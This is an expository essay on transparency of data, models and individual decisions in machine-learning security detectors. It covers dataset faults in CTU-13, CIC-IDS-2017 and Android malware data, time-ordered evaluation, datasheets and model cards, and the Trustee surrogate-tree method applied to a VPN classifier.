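# Data, Model and Decision Transparency in AI Security Systems

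## What do data, model and decision transparency mean?

Data transparency, model transparency and decision transparency are three kinds of knowledge that people can have about a machine-learning system. In computer security, the system is usually a detector, a program that reads network traffic, files or user activity and picks out what looks hostile. Older detectors match activity against signatures, which are fixed patterns that experts wrote from known attacks. A learning-based detector derives its own patterns from past examples, and often even its builders cannot say what those patterns are. Firms still let these detectors block connections and isolate computers, so somebody has to be able to check whether they work and why.

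The detector in the following example is an intrusion detection system. *Explainable AI-based Intrusion Detection System for Industry 5.0* (Khan, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system as one that automatically analyzes events in a computer or network in real time for signs of a security problem.

### How a learning-based detector comes to raise an alert

Building an AI security system starts with data, such as the public dataset CTU-13. *SoK* (Nadeem, Vos and colleagues, 2022), a review of 74 studies of explainable machine learning in security, uses this dataset in a worked example. Each CTU-13 entry is a NetFlow record, which gives a network connection's start time, duration, protocol, ports, direction, and packet and byte counts, but not its contents. These measured properties are called features. Each record also has a label, benign or malicious. The dataset holds 64,855,215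 benign records and 1,535,374 malicious ones, which come from virtual machines (simulated computers) infected with real malware.

Training means running an algorithm that adjusts a model until its outputs fit the labels. Nadeem and colleagues trained a gradient boosting machine, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier trees. It reached a balanced accuracy of 86.4%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of malicious records the model catches and the share of benign records it leaves alone. A detector that never raised an alert would score 50% on this measure, even though it would classify 97.7% of the records correctly.

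Once the system is running, the model scores each new connection. The operator sets a threshold, and a score that reaches it triggers an alert. An analyst in a security operations centre investigates the alert and decides what to do. Let *D* be the labelled records, *f* the model trained on *D*, *x* a new connection and *t* the threshold. The system raises an alert when *f*(*x*) ≥ *t*.

Suppose a computer in a firm's accounts department opens a connection to an outside server on an unusual port and sends 40 megabytes in six minutes. The recorded start time is 02:47. The model's score is 0.91, above the threshold of 0.80, so an alert appears on the analyst's screen. The computer may belong to a botnet, a group of infected machines controlled remotely, or it may be running a backup that a colleague moved to the early morning.

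### Three things to know about one alert

Data transparency concerns *D*. It means knowing where the training and test data came from, how people labelled and split them, and what they leave out. For the 02:47 alert, this includes knowing which networks the builders recorded, at what hours, and who decided which connections were malicious. If the builders recorded infected machines overnight and healthy ones during office hours, start time separates the two labels almost perfectly, though it has nothing to do with botnets. A pattern that predicts the label in the dataset but is irrelevant to the security problem is a shortcut. If the builders cut the test data from the same recordings, the test data contain the shortcut too, and the test results look excellent. Anyone who had seen the recording schedule could have predicted the problem before training began. The danger is realistic, since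 start time was among the features in the worked example that Nadeem and colleagues used to show designers how to look for such artefacts.

Model transparency means knowing how the trained model *f* turns inputs into outputs in general. This includes knowing whether the score goes up at night for every connection or only for large uploads, and whether the same 40 megabytes would pass unnoticed at two in the afternoon. If the model is a short decision tree, a person can read the answers directly from it. If it is a large collection of trees or a neural network, a person can inspect its internal computations or train a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complex one. A surrogate is reliable only to the extent that its behaviour matches that of the original, which is called its fidelity.

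Decision transparency concerns the single case, *x* together with *f*(*x*) and *t*. It requires an explanation of why the system gave a particular output, including which features pushed the score to 0.91, and a record from which somebody can reconstruct the decision. The record is as important as the explanation. It includes the input exactly as it reached the model, the model version, the threshold in force that night, and what the analyst did next. Suppose the accounts department is in Tokyo and the network sensor stamps its records in Coordinated Universal Time, nine hours behind. The upload stamped 02:47 then took place at 11:47 in the morning, so the alert is wrong even if the training data and the rule about night-time uploads are sound. The analyst needs the stored input and the sensor's settings to find the error.

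Knowing a lot about one of the data, the model or its decisions probably does not make up for knowing little about another. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020) observes that a person may be able to follow a few paths from input to output in a large program that is far too complex to understand as a whole. Being able to follow one path, such as one that ends immediately in an error message, does not make the program transparent. Creel concludes that it is reasonable to separate the transparency of individual predictions from that of the model, and that neither can replace the other. Explanations of a model or its predictions cannot replace information about the data either. Nadeem and colleagues point out that explanation methods only become usable once a model exists. These methods can hint that something in the data was odd, for example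 by revealing a suspicious reliance on start time, but they cannot show who labelled the records.

### Interpretability, explanation and audit

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) criticized papers for calling their models interpretable without defining the term, and argued that it covers several distinct ideas. Usage was still imprecise six years later, when Nadeem and colleagues noted that the literature used "explainable" and "interpretable" machine learning interchangeably.

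Transparency is about what people know or can find out, and it applies to data and records as well as to models. Interpretability is a property of models that are simple enough for a person to follow directly. Explainability is a looser term, and usually means that some method can produce an account of what a model does. If a separate method produces that account after training, it is called a post-hoc explanation, and it can be false. A reader can misunderstand a short decision tree, but the tree is the model itself, not a separate description that could be wrong about it.

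Researchers do not agree on which models are interpretable. Nadeem and colleagues class random forests, which combine the outputs of many decision trees, as black boxes, while Khan and colleagues list them as self-explanatory. Lipton denies that any family of models is inherently interpretable. A deep enough tree, or a linear model with enough inputs, could be less transparent than a compact neural network. A person can read a tree with six branches that mentions port numbers and bytes, but not one with six thousand branches. Nadeem and colleagues also found work that replaced feature names with integers, which turned an otherwise readable system into a black box.

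The terms "white-box" and "black-box" are also confusing because they have two meanings. Nadeem and colleagues use them for types of model, so linear regression is white-box and a neural network is black-box. Auditors use them for levels of access. Black-box access is permission only to send inputs and see outputs, while white-box access is permission to inspect the model's parameters and internal computations. A model can therefore be white-box in one sense and black-box in the other. An auditor with white-box access to a huge neural network may still have little idea what it does, and a vendor can give outsiders only black-box access to a six-branch decision tree.

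People also use transparency for debugging and auditing, which require different standards of evidence. Debugging is finding and correcting the cause of a fault, and the people who build or run the system usually do it. In an audit, someone who did not build the system checks it against stated claims or requirements. An engineer who suspects that the start-time feature is causing a fault can delete it, retrain the model and check whether the fault disappears; a wrong guess wastes only an afternoon. An auditor might begin with a vendor's claim that the detector's false-positive rate, the share of harmless connections it wrongly flags, is below one in a thousand, and must sign a verdict on that claim. Hints that are good enough for the engineer may be useless to the auditor, particularly if the vendor chose which ones to share.

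Openness differs from auditability. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024) classifies auditability under accountability and treats transparency separately. This separation seems right because a vendor can publish a great deal about a detector without letting anyone check any of it.

### Who needs to know what

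Nadeem and colleagues sorted the security literature by who uses the explanations and found three groups. Model users, such as analysts, want help with decisions. Model designers want to verify that the model works as intended and that the explanations are sound. Adversaries want to improve their attacks. More than 48% of the studies were about decision support for model users. Other studies applied explanation methods to security tasks without saying whom the explanations were for. Nadeem and colleagues objected to this because a designer and an analyst may have very different expertise.

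For the 02:47 alert, the designer wants to know whether the model relies on start time across millions of connections, and whether the recording schedule is the cause. The analyst, who has more alerts waiting, needs to know what was unusual about this upload, in terms she can check against the firm's backup schedule. She may also have to justify the decision to other people. Nadeem and colleagues mention contractual obligations, and courts that do not admit a model's output as evidence unless a forensic analyst can show how it links to the case.

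Their map does not separately include the auditor or the person affected by a decision. The auditor needs the origin of the data, a way to test the model, and a sample of past decisions that the vendor did not pick. The affected person here is the employee whose computer the firm has just cut off from the network. She probably has no interest in the model as a whole, but she wants to know what evidence the system used against her and how to dispute it. Lipton, writing about a proposed European right to explanation, thought that a useful explanation for this purpose would have to make falsifiable claims and offer a natural way to contest them. "Your computer behaved anomalously" is too vague to dispute, but the employee in Tokyo can show that "Your computer sent 40 megabytes to an outside server at 02:47" is false.

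Attackers also read what defenders disclose. If a botnet operator learns that uploads at night raise the score, he can upload in the morning instead. Nadeem and colleagues advise designers to consider limiting access to their explanations, and Khan and colleagues call explainability in security a double-edged sword. How much attackers gain is an empirical question, and the answer depends on what the defender has disclosed.

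### Other ways to divide the subject

Dividing transparency into data, model and decision is a working convention. It is useful because each part corresponds to something an auditor can ask for, but other writers have divided the subject differently, and their schemes reveal some weaknesses in this one.

The closest classification to this one is in McCormack and Bendechache's survey of 63 publications, which proposes classes for data, model and outcome transparency. Their data class covers collection, assumptions and processing, and is close to data transparency as defined above. Their outcome class extends beyond the single decision to the system's potential impact on society and people's ability to challenge a result. They evaluate traceability mostly under accountability, whereas decision transparency includes the record. They also define each class as a capacity of the system, which a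 detector with perfect logs has even if its vendor shows the logs to nobody and an auditor learns nothing.

Lipton's scheme is almost entirely about model transparency. A model is *simulatable* if a person can work through every calculation from the input and parameters in reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. *Algorithmic transparency* is a property of the learning algorithm, for instance when there is a proof that training will converge to a unique solution. In the notation above, it concerns the step from *D* to *f*, which does not fit clearly under data, model or decision transparency.

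Later papers have kept Lipton's terms but changed their meaning. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) nests the three notions, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent, which Lipton did not claim. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts models by the same three terms and limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable. But it calls a model algorithmically transparent if the mathematical path from input to output is fully open to scrutiny. This definition concerns *f*, and a model could meet it without meeting Lipton's. Anyone assessing a vendor's claim of algorithmic transparency therefore needs to ask which algorithm the vendor means.

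Creel's division comes instead from scientific computing. *Functional transparency* is knowing which algorithm a program carries out. *Structural transparency* is knowing how the code realises that algorithm. *Run transparency* is knowing the program as it actually ran on one occasion, including the hardware and the input data. In one of Creel's examples of a run-level fault, cosmic rays flip bits in the data stored on a high-altitude balloon telescope, which reading the algorithm would not reveal.

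Run transparency spans both data and decision transparency. It covers what a log of the 02:47 alert would contain: the input as received, the state of the machine and the faulty clock. Creel also includes the case of risk scores in criminal sentencing, where the number of prior arrests is racially skewed because of the way police make arrests. She writes that detecting this skew requires knowing how people collected the data and how the values are distributed. An auditor of a security system would look for the log in the firm's operations centre and the collection history with whoever built the dataset, so it is more useful to separate the two when auditing.

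Structural transparency reveals a gap in the division into data, model and decision transparency, because feature-extraction code is neither training data nor a learned model. This code has to turn raw network packets into NetFlow records before any model processes them, and it can contain bugs. Creel describes how cosmologists ran the same calculation through two standard software packages and discovered coding errors that their field had not known about. A sensible stopgap is to count the code with the data when checking how the training set was produced, and with the decision when checking how one input was produced.

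Jenna Burrell, whose 2016 article Creel quotes, classified the causes of opacity into three kinds. An organisation may keep a system secret, the people examining it may lack the technical training to understand it, or the high-dimensional mathematics of machine learning may not match the way people reason. Any of these can affect the data, the model or the decision. A firm may withhold its training data because they contain customers' traffic, a manager may be unable to read a NetFlow record, and a model of a thousand trees may be too complex for anyone to follow. The remedies have little in common, since publishing a model's parameters does not help a person who cannot read them. Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023) likewise argue in *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* that the best strategy for making a system transparent varies from case to case.

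Burrell's distinction also helps in assessing sweeping claims about opacity. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) holds that any system based on neural networks is opaque both in practice and in principle. Even if this is true of the learned model, a firm can still document the training data and keep a log. Where these records are missing, someone either withheld them or neglected to keep them.

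The official vocabulary is different again. In November 2025 the International Organization for Standardization published *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), a standard that lists the information different stakeholders may need. It covers context, system, model and dataset, but not the individual decision. This is understandable because vendors write much of the documentation before the system has made any decisions, but a complete set of documents could still leave the analyst's question about 02:47 unanswered.

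### Why security is different

Much of the literature on transparency concerns medicine, credit or criminal justice, and its lessons apply only partly to security. The most obvious difference is that evading the model is a routine part of an attacker's work. People game models in other fields too. Lipton gives the example of people who raise their credit scores by asking for higher credit limits, which improves their debt ratio without changing their ability to repay. A botnet operator does much the same by moving an upload from night to morning. Model transparency in security therefore has to include knowing which features an attacker can easily change. It also goes out of date, because a careful description of last year's training data may be little help in understanding this year's attacks. Nadeem and colleagues list concept drift, the gradual change in what a model has to recognise, among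 the problems that call for explanation methods specific to security.

Attacks are also rare. About 2.3% of the records in CTU-13 are malicious, even though the researchers deliberately monitored infected machines. The share is likely to be far smaller on an ordinary company network, so even a low false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than real ones. Most of the decisions an analyst wants explained may then be mistakes, and a good explanation lets her recognize them quickly.

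The reliability of labels also depends on how they were assigned. Researchers who infect a virtual machine themselves know that it is infected, but a firm that trains a detector on its own traffic has no such knowledge. Its "malicious" records are typically those that an analyst or an older detector caught, and its "benign" records are those that nobody flagged, which may include attacks. If an intruder went unnoticed for a year, the intruder's traffic would be labelled benign. The model would learn to treat it as normal, and this would be scored as correct on a test set labelled the same way.

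## What can the training and test data tell an auditor?

An auditor who receives a detector's test score needs to know which data produced it. A useful record covers where the data came from, when it was collected, how it was labelled, how many examples are in each class, how the raw data was processed into model input, how the data was split between training and testing, and what the builders know is missing.

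For the detector behind the 02:47 alert, such a record might fit on two pages, and an auditor could use it to find two problems without examining the model. The recording schedule would reveal the start-time shortcut. The record might also state that the builders labelled every connection from an infected machine as malicious. Some of those labels would be wrong, because an infected machine still makes harmless connections to check for software updates and set its clock.

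The standard form for this record is the datasheet, which Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021). It is a list of questions for the builders of a dataset to answer: why they made it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, what people should and should not use it for, and who maintains it. In *AI Data Transparency* (2024), Worth, Snaith and colleagues distinguish datasheets, which mainly help developers use a dataset properly, from documents that tell a wider audience which datasets went into a particular AI system. An auditor needs both, because even a thorough datasheet for CTU-13 would not show whether a vendor had trained on it, or on which part.

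### Data faults in leading research

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) lists ten common mistakes and reports how often they appeared in 30 papers from the four leading security conferences. Two reviewers assessed each paper independently, then discussed it in front of a third. Sampling bias, where the data do not represent the real problem, was at least partly present in 90% of the papers, and data snooping, where training uses information nobody would have in practice, in 73%. Every paper had at least three of the ten mistakes.

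These figures include papers in which the mistake was only partly present. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (2024), a later version of the study, reports that sampling bias was fully present in 60% of the papers and data snooping in 57%. The reviewers also chose the 30 papers as prominent examples rather than at random, so the percentages may not hold for the whole field. But they gave authors the benefit of the doubt. Arp and colleagues contacted 135 authors, and all 49 who replied accepted that their paper might suffer from at least one of the mistakes.

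The reviewers sometimes could not reach a verdict, for instance on data snooping when a paper did not describe how the researchers had split or normalised the data. If a researcher computes word weights over a whole dataset before setting the test part aside, the test data influence the model. An auditor cannot detect this from the final score, only from a description of the steps or from the code.

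### Malware from one store, harmless apps from another

Arp and colleagues measured how much sampling bias can distort results. Many researchers take Android apps from AndroZoo, a collection of more than 11 million apps from 18 sources. Roughly 80% of these apps come from Google Play, the official store, but about 70% of those that ten virus scanners flag come from Chinese stores. A researcher who ignores origin therefore gets harmless apps mostly from Google Play and malware mostly from Chinese stores.

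To test the effect, they built two datasets around the same 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play. They added 1,000 malicious apps from two Chinese stores to one dataset and 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play to the other. They then trained a model on each dataset, using the features of Drebin, a well-known malware detector. The model was a linear support vector machine, a simple model that gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights.

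The detector's recall, the share of malicious apps it catches, fell from 0.964 with the Chinese malware to 0.846 with the Google Play malware. The same switch lowered the recall of a second detector, Opseqs, from 0.883 to 0.734. The first detector's accuracy, the share of all apps it classified correctly, fell only from 0.994 to 0.980. Ten out of every eleven apps in the data were harmless, so a program that passed every app would have had an accuracy of 0.909.

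The model's weights suggested a cause. The web address play.google.com was one of the five features that counted most towards a harmless verdict. In the first dataset, every harmless app came from Google Play and no malicious app did, so an address associated with that store helped the model separate the two labels. The address became much less useful once the malware came from Google Play too. Arp and colleagues concluded that the model had learned to tell the stores apart instead of recognising malware. That probably explains most of the result, but malware that has got into Google's own store may also be harder to recognise, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

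A small table with a row for each store and a column for each label would have shown the problem before training. In the first dataset, no store would have had entries in both columns. A vendor could give an auditor such a table without handing over any apps.

### CIC-IDS-2017 before and after correction

Faults in network data can be harder to see. CIC-IDS-2017, from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, is among the most used datasets for testing intrusion detection. Its builders staged office activity and attacks on a test network. *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (2024) gives the dates as 3 to 7 July 2017. The builders turned the traffic into more than 2.8 million flows, each meant to summarise one connection in about 80 features.

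*Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, 2021) examined the raw packets and the source code of the program that had produced the dataset's flows. A connection under TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic, normally closes after both sides have sent a closing packet. But the program ended the flow at the first closing packet and turned the remaining packets into a new flow with the same label. These meaningless fragments made up 25.9% of the dataset.

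The labels were also faulty because the builders had marked every flow between attacker and victim during the attack's time window as an attack, even though many of these flows contained nothing. In the botnet traffic, the controlling server refused two out of three connections from the infected machines. One attack tool, meant to hold a web server's connections open, did not work because the version used sent requests to close them.

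Engelen and colleagues rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the traffic. They gave empty attack flows a new label, "attempted", and counted them as benign in their tests. Then they trained a random forest on three quarters of each version of the dataset and tested it on the rest. The table gives their results for selected classes. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of alerts that are correct.

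| Class | Flows, original | Flows, corrected | F1, original | F1, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 1,956 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Web password guessing | 1,507 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| SQL injection | 21 | 12 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Port scan | 158,842 | 159,023 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Overall accuracy was 0.99 before and after the correction, because benign flows and a few large attack classes dominate the total. An auditor who saw only that number would have had no reason to suspect a problem. From the original data, the model had learned to identify the botnet by reset packets, which accompany failed connections, so it was detecting refused connections rather than botnet traffic.

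The higher scores do not show that the corrected model would catch more botnets in a real network, because the correction changed the test data as well as the training data and removed flows that were hard for the model to classify. The correction also depends on a judgement about flows in which an infected machine tries and fails to reach its controller. Engelen and colleagues relabelled these flows because a detector that examines each flow in isolation cannot tell them from ordinary failed connections. However, an analyst would still want to know about them, since the machine is infected.

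Corrections to a dataset also need checking. The published table lists 447,362 attempted flows, but repairing the fragments reduced the number of benign flows by exactly that amount. The attack classes lost only 9,103 flows at the step that introduced the "attempted" label, so the larger figure looks like a mistake.

In *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances*, Lanvin and colleagues report further faults, including duplicated packets, packets in the wrong order, and attacks that the builders had not labelled correctly. If an attack is labelled benign in the test data, catching it counts as a false alarm.

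Even with correct labels, a dataset can mislead if its staged attacks are badly designed. Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024), in *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, examined seven intrusion datasets, including CTU-13, and found questionable design choices in all of them. In CIC-IDS-2017, every denial-of-service attack, which tries to make a server unavailable, hit the same default web page, so the server's responses were nearly always the same size. In 97% of the attack flows, they were within about 1% of 11,595 bytes, a value that did not occur in the benign traffic. A neural network called LUCID had an accuracy of 0.997 on these attacks, but Flood and colleagues matched it with a random forest that used only flow duration and two measures of size. LUCID may be a good detector, but this dataset cannot show whether its complexity is useful.

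Researchers still use CIC-IDS-2017. The survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) judged the quality of that dataset and its 2018 successor inadequate after listing the errors that users had reported. *Hybrid Topological Data Analysis and LSTM Networks for Enhanced Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) called CIC-IDS-2017 "a top standard" and gave its size as the original total of over 2.8 million flows.

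Other recent work is more careful. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) started from a corrected release, then removed exact duplicates and flows with conflicting labels. That left 7,695 port-scan flows, compared with 159,023 in Engelen and colleagues' version. Duplicates can end up in both the training and test sets, which lets a model score well by memorising. The cleaning also left only 104 web attacks, 32 of them for testing, so each missed attack lowers recall for that class by about three percentage points. The study excluded Heartbleed, an attack on a flaw in encryption software, because only eleven flows remained.

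An auditor also has to ask which version of a dataset the vendor used. *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (2022) compared the class counts that different researchers reported for CIC-IDS-2017 and found that they had tested on different interpretations of it, some with whole classes missing. This may partly explain why careful studies contradict one another. In *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, Le (2026) describes one comparison that ranks random forests first with 99.9% accuracy, another that favours deep feed-forward networks and a third that favours recurrent networks. Le attributes the disagreement to differences in test design, which can change a score by more than the gaps between the algorithms.

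Newer and larger datasets have similar problems. OpTC, from the US defence research agency DARPA, covers a large computer system over a long period and includes slow, targeted intrusions. Majorczyk, Pilastre and Dijoud (2025) reported that it has errors, imprecise official labels and poor documentation. These problems make it unclear how well detectors tested on OpTC really perform.

### Splitting the data by date

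Attackers change their methods, so the date of each example matters. Suppose a family of malware appears in March and its developers release new variants until June. If researchers shuffle the year's apps before splitting them, some June variants end up in the training data and some March variants in the test data. The model is then tested on March variants after training on variants that did not exist in March. Arp and colleagues call this temporal snooping. They deliberately ignored dates in their own Android experiment, so even the recall of 0.846 is probably too high.

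Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues propose a remedy in *TESSERACT* (2019), a framework for testing malware detectors. Every training example must be older than every test example. Harmless and malicious apps must also come from the same periods, because a model that sees old malware and new harmless apps can learn to tell old from new. The test data must contain a realistic share of malware. They report performance for each successive period, so a reader can see how fast performance declines and judge when the model needs retraining.

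Test data with an unrealistic share of attacks can greatly understate the false alarms an analyst will face. In an example from Arp and colleagues, a detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless events. With one attack for every hundred harmless events, it raises 100 false alarms for every 99 correct alerts. If the test data contained equal numbers of attacks and harmless events, 99% of the same detector's alerts would be correct.

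To check for temporal snooping, an auditor needs the date on which each example appeared and the date on which it received its label. Labels change as virus scanners catch up with new malware, so a label from today may reflect knowledge that the model's builders could not have had when the app was new. Some datasets are unsuitable for a time-ordered test. CIC-IDS-2017 covers five days, and each attack ran in its own time window, so an early cut-off would leave some attacks out of the training data. The test would then measure how well the model handles unfamiliar attacks, which is useful, but not how its performance declines over months.

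### Language models and undisclosed training data

Security researchers also use large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text, to find and repair vulnerable code. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) reviewed all 72 papers centred on such models that eight leading security and software-engineering conferences published in 2023 and 2024. Fifteen reviewers checked them for nine kinds of mistake. Every paper had at least one, and the papers openly discussed only 15.7% of the instances.

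Several of the nine concern data, including leakage, where test examples were also in the model's training data. The reviewers found leakage in more than a fifth of the papers, but often could record it only as "likely present" because many providers no longer publish details of their training data. If a set of vulnerable programs was on the public internet before the model's training cut-off, the model may well have trained on it, but an outsider cannot confirm this.

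Evertz and colleagues put 20% of the test data into fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a model to a task, to estimate the effect of leaked test data. F1 rose by about 0.08 to 0.11, and the increase was almost linear in the amount leaked. A leak during the model's original training might have a different effect, since the test examples would be a tiny part of the training text. An auditor can reduce the risk by testing on vulnerabilities that became public after the training cut-off, as long as the provider stated that date correctly and has not updated the model since.

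Preprocessing can also make a correct label wrong. Language models read text in units called tokens and can process only a limited number at once. Evertz and colleagues found that about 49% of vulnerable functions were longer than 512 tokens, a common limit. Cutting a function off at that point may remove the flaw and leave a harmless-looking fragment that is still labeled vulnerable. Training examples can therefore be wrong even if the dataset's documentation is flawless.

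### What vendors disclose

Academic papers at least describe their data. To find out how much is public about systems in use, Worth and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a collection of reported harms and failures, for incidents between January 2022 and March 2024 that mentioned data. From the 135 results, they identified 54 distinct systems. For 29 of these, they could not identify the underlying model, so they could not look for its training data.

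They scored the other 25 models on ten indicators from Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, such as the size, sources and licensing of the data. The average was 2 out of 10, and nine scored zero. Ten of the 25 had some public information about how the developers curated the data, but only six had any about the sources, and none had any about licences.

One researcher did the sampling and scoring, using only public documents and without giving the companies a chance to respond. Most of the 25 models were behind chatbots and image generators, and the indicators came from work on such models. The study is therefore weak evidence about intrusion detectors, whose vendors may disclose more to customers under contract than they publish. Its more useful finding for an auditor is that a request for training data achieves nothing until the vendor has said which models the product contains.

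### Private traffic and faults that nobody recorded

Security vendors have better reasons than most for withholding data. Network traffic can contain private messages, internal addresses and the names of a firm's customers. Engelen and colleagues list real traffic and the absence of private information among the properties of a reliable dataset, but the two are hard to combine. The builders of CIC-IDS-2017 could publish all their traffic because they had staged it. Outsiders can inspect artificial datasets like this one closely, but the traffic most like a real customer's usually stays private.

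A vendor whose customers are confidential can still disclose the collection dates, the labelling rules, the number of examples per class and a table of sources against labels, with codes in place of customers' names. An auditor could also examine a sample of the raw traffic on the vendor's premises under a confidentiality agreement. Without such a check, she has to rely on the vendor's summary. Engelen and colleagues chose CIC-IDS-2017 partly because it was well documented, yet they found that its published attack times were imprecise.

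Builders also cannot list a gap they do not know about. The broken flows in CIC-IDS-2017 came from a misunderstanding of TCP, so a datasheet written in good faith would have described them as complete connections. Finding the mistake required the raw packets and the source code.

Even a complete and accurate record would leave some faults undetected. Arp and colleagues studied systems that identify programmers by their style, using 1,632 files from 204 entrants in a programming competition. Everyone had solved the same eight problems, so the classes were perfectly balanced and the subject matter could not identify an author. But Arp and colleagues compared the files and found that many entrants had pasted personal templates into every one, including code that they never used. When the researchers removed the unused code from the test files, the accuracy of two leading systems dropped by 48%.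 Retraining the systems without that code still left their accuracy 6% and 7% below the original results.

An auditor also cannot tell from data records whether a model has used a shortcut available in the data. Engelen and colleagues could see from the traffic that failed connections were common in the botnet class, but they had to measure which features influenced the trained random forest to learn that it relied on those connections.

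## What can be learned from access to the model itself?

There are three ways to find out whether the 02:47 detector learned the start-time shortcut. If the model is simple enough, a person can read it directly; otherwise, she can train a simpler surrogate to imitate it and read that. If she has the model's files, she can also inspect its parameters (the numbers that training adjusted) and its activations (the intermediate values it computes for each input).

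Reading and inspection require the model itself, but fitting a surrogate takes only black-box access and a supply of realistic inputs, so an outside auditor can sometimes do it.

Reading the model is the most reliable of the three methods because it involves no imitation. If the detector were a six-branch decision tree with start time at the top, an engineer would see that within a minute. She would still have to know what the features mean. A rule about "byte 49" is easy to read but useless until somebody looks up what byte 49 contains.

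### Model cards and version records

Before examining a model, an auditor needs to know that it is the one in use. A version record identifies the exact model by listing its file with a cryptographic fingerprint, the training data, the code and settings, and the dates it entered and left service. If the vendor retrained the detector a week after the 02:47 alert, an investigator can use the record to find which model produced the score of 0.91.

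A model card is a short document that a developer publishes with a trained model. It typically covers the model's intended uses, how the developer tested it, how well it performed on different kinds of input, and its known limits. A card for the 02:47 detector might state that the vendor had tested it only on networks in one time zone, which someone using it in Tokyo would want to know. The card doesn't prove the vendor's claims, but it gives an auditor specific claims to check. It should name the model version it describes, because vendors retrain security models as attacks change.

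### How Trustee builds a surrogate

Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, presented Trustee, a program that builds surrogates for network-security models in the form of decision trees. It needs a model that it can query and a dataset, preferably the one that trained the model. It works as follows:

1. Trustee runs every record through the model and uses the model's outputs as labels. The tree will therefore learn what the model does, whether or not the model is right.
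2. It draws a random sample of the records, trains a tree on part of the sample and tests the tree on the rest.
3. It finds the test records on which the tree and the model disagree, and adds them to the dataset again with the model's outputs. Later samples then contain more of the difficult cases. After repeating the sampling, training and correction many times, it keeps the tree that matches the model best.
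4. It prunes this tree to its top *k* branches, ranked by how many records each branch classifies.
5. It repeats the whole procedure several times and returns the tree that agrees most often with the others.

Jacobs and colleagues suggest starting with samples of 30% of the data, 50 rounds of correction, ten repetitions and *k* = 10. With these settings, Trustee trains 500 trees to produce its final tree.

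A tree that closely imitates a complicated model can be too large to read, so it has to be pruned. One tree in the study had 899 nodes. But in security, ranking branches by the number of records can place an important attack low in the ranking, because it may account for very few records. Jacobs and colleagues dealt with this in one case by training on data in which every class was equally common.

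Trustee's last step is to choose the most typical tree, which guards against a misleading tree from an unlucky sample. When Jacobs and colleagues ran Trustee 50 times without this step, most of the trees made nearly the same decisions, but a few agreed with the rest only about 80% of the time. The step removes such outliers, but it does not help if all the trees miss the same thing.

Let *f* be the model and *g* the tree. For models that assign classes, fidelity is the F1 score of *g*(*x*) with *f*(*x*) in place of the correct label. A fidelity of 1 means that the tree and the model gave the same answer for every record tested. Accuracy instead compares answers with the correct labels. If a detector wrongly flags every night-time backup and the tree does too, these errors lower the tree's accuracy but not its fidelity.

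Some detectors output a number, such as an anomaly score. Jacobs and colleagues then measure fidelity as

*R*² = 1 − Σ(*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*))² / Σ(*f*(*x*) − *m*)²,

where *m* is the model's average output. A perfect imitation scores 1, and a tree that always outputs the average scores 0. A tree that does worse than the average gets a negative score.

### A perfect imitation of a VPN classifier

A virtual private network (VPN) carries traffic inside an encrypted connection. Jacobs and colleagues examined a published neural network that was meant to tell VPN traffic from other traffic using 784 bytes from each session. Its developers had reported precision and recall of at least 99.9%. Trustee produced a decision tree with only three splits, each testing one byte, that matched every decision the network made on the test data.

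The most important rule tested whether byte 49 had a value of 17 or less. Jacobs and colleagues had to look at the raw files to understand this rule. The non-VPN samples all included an Ethernet header, which holds addresses for the local network, but roughly 90% of the VPN samples did not. Byte 49 therefore usually held different information in the two kinds of file. In most VPN samples, it gave the transport protocol, which was 6 for TCP or 17 for UDP. In non-VPN samples, it was part of the hardware address of the computer that sent the traffic, and was usually a larger number. Two computers had a low number in that position, and the tree used another byte to deal with such exceptions.

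None of this has anything to do with VPNs. To test whether the network followed the tree's rules, Jacobs and colleagues changed bytes 43, 47 and 49 in the VPN samples to resemble non-VPN traffic. If the network had followed those rules, it would have misclassified every VPN sample. Instead, its average F1 stayed at 0.955, the same as on the unaltered validation data.

They then altered longer stretches of the input. Changing bytes 32 to 63 reduced F1 to 0.856, and changing the first 64 bytes reduced it to 0.734. Changing the first 128 bytes reduced F1 to 0.398 and average recall to 0.555, little better than chance. The other 656 bytes were intact, so the network had evidently learned almost nothing useful from them.

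The tree and the network agreed on the test data because the headers contained many clues to the same answer. Three bytes were enough for the tree. The network could use other clues, and it still classified correctly when those three bytes no longer helped, so deleting them would not have fixed the classifier. Fidelity measures agreement only on the records tested, so even a perfect score does not mean that the tree contains everything the model can use.

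The tree was still useful because it directed attention to the headers, where the fault was. The evidence that the network depended on these headers came from altering the input and querying the network again, which an auditor with black-box access could also do.

### A thousand missed Heartbleed attacks

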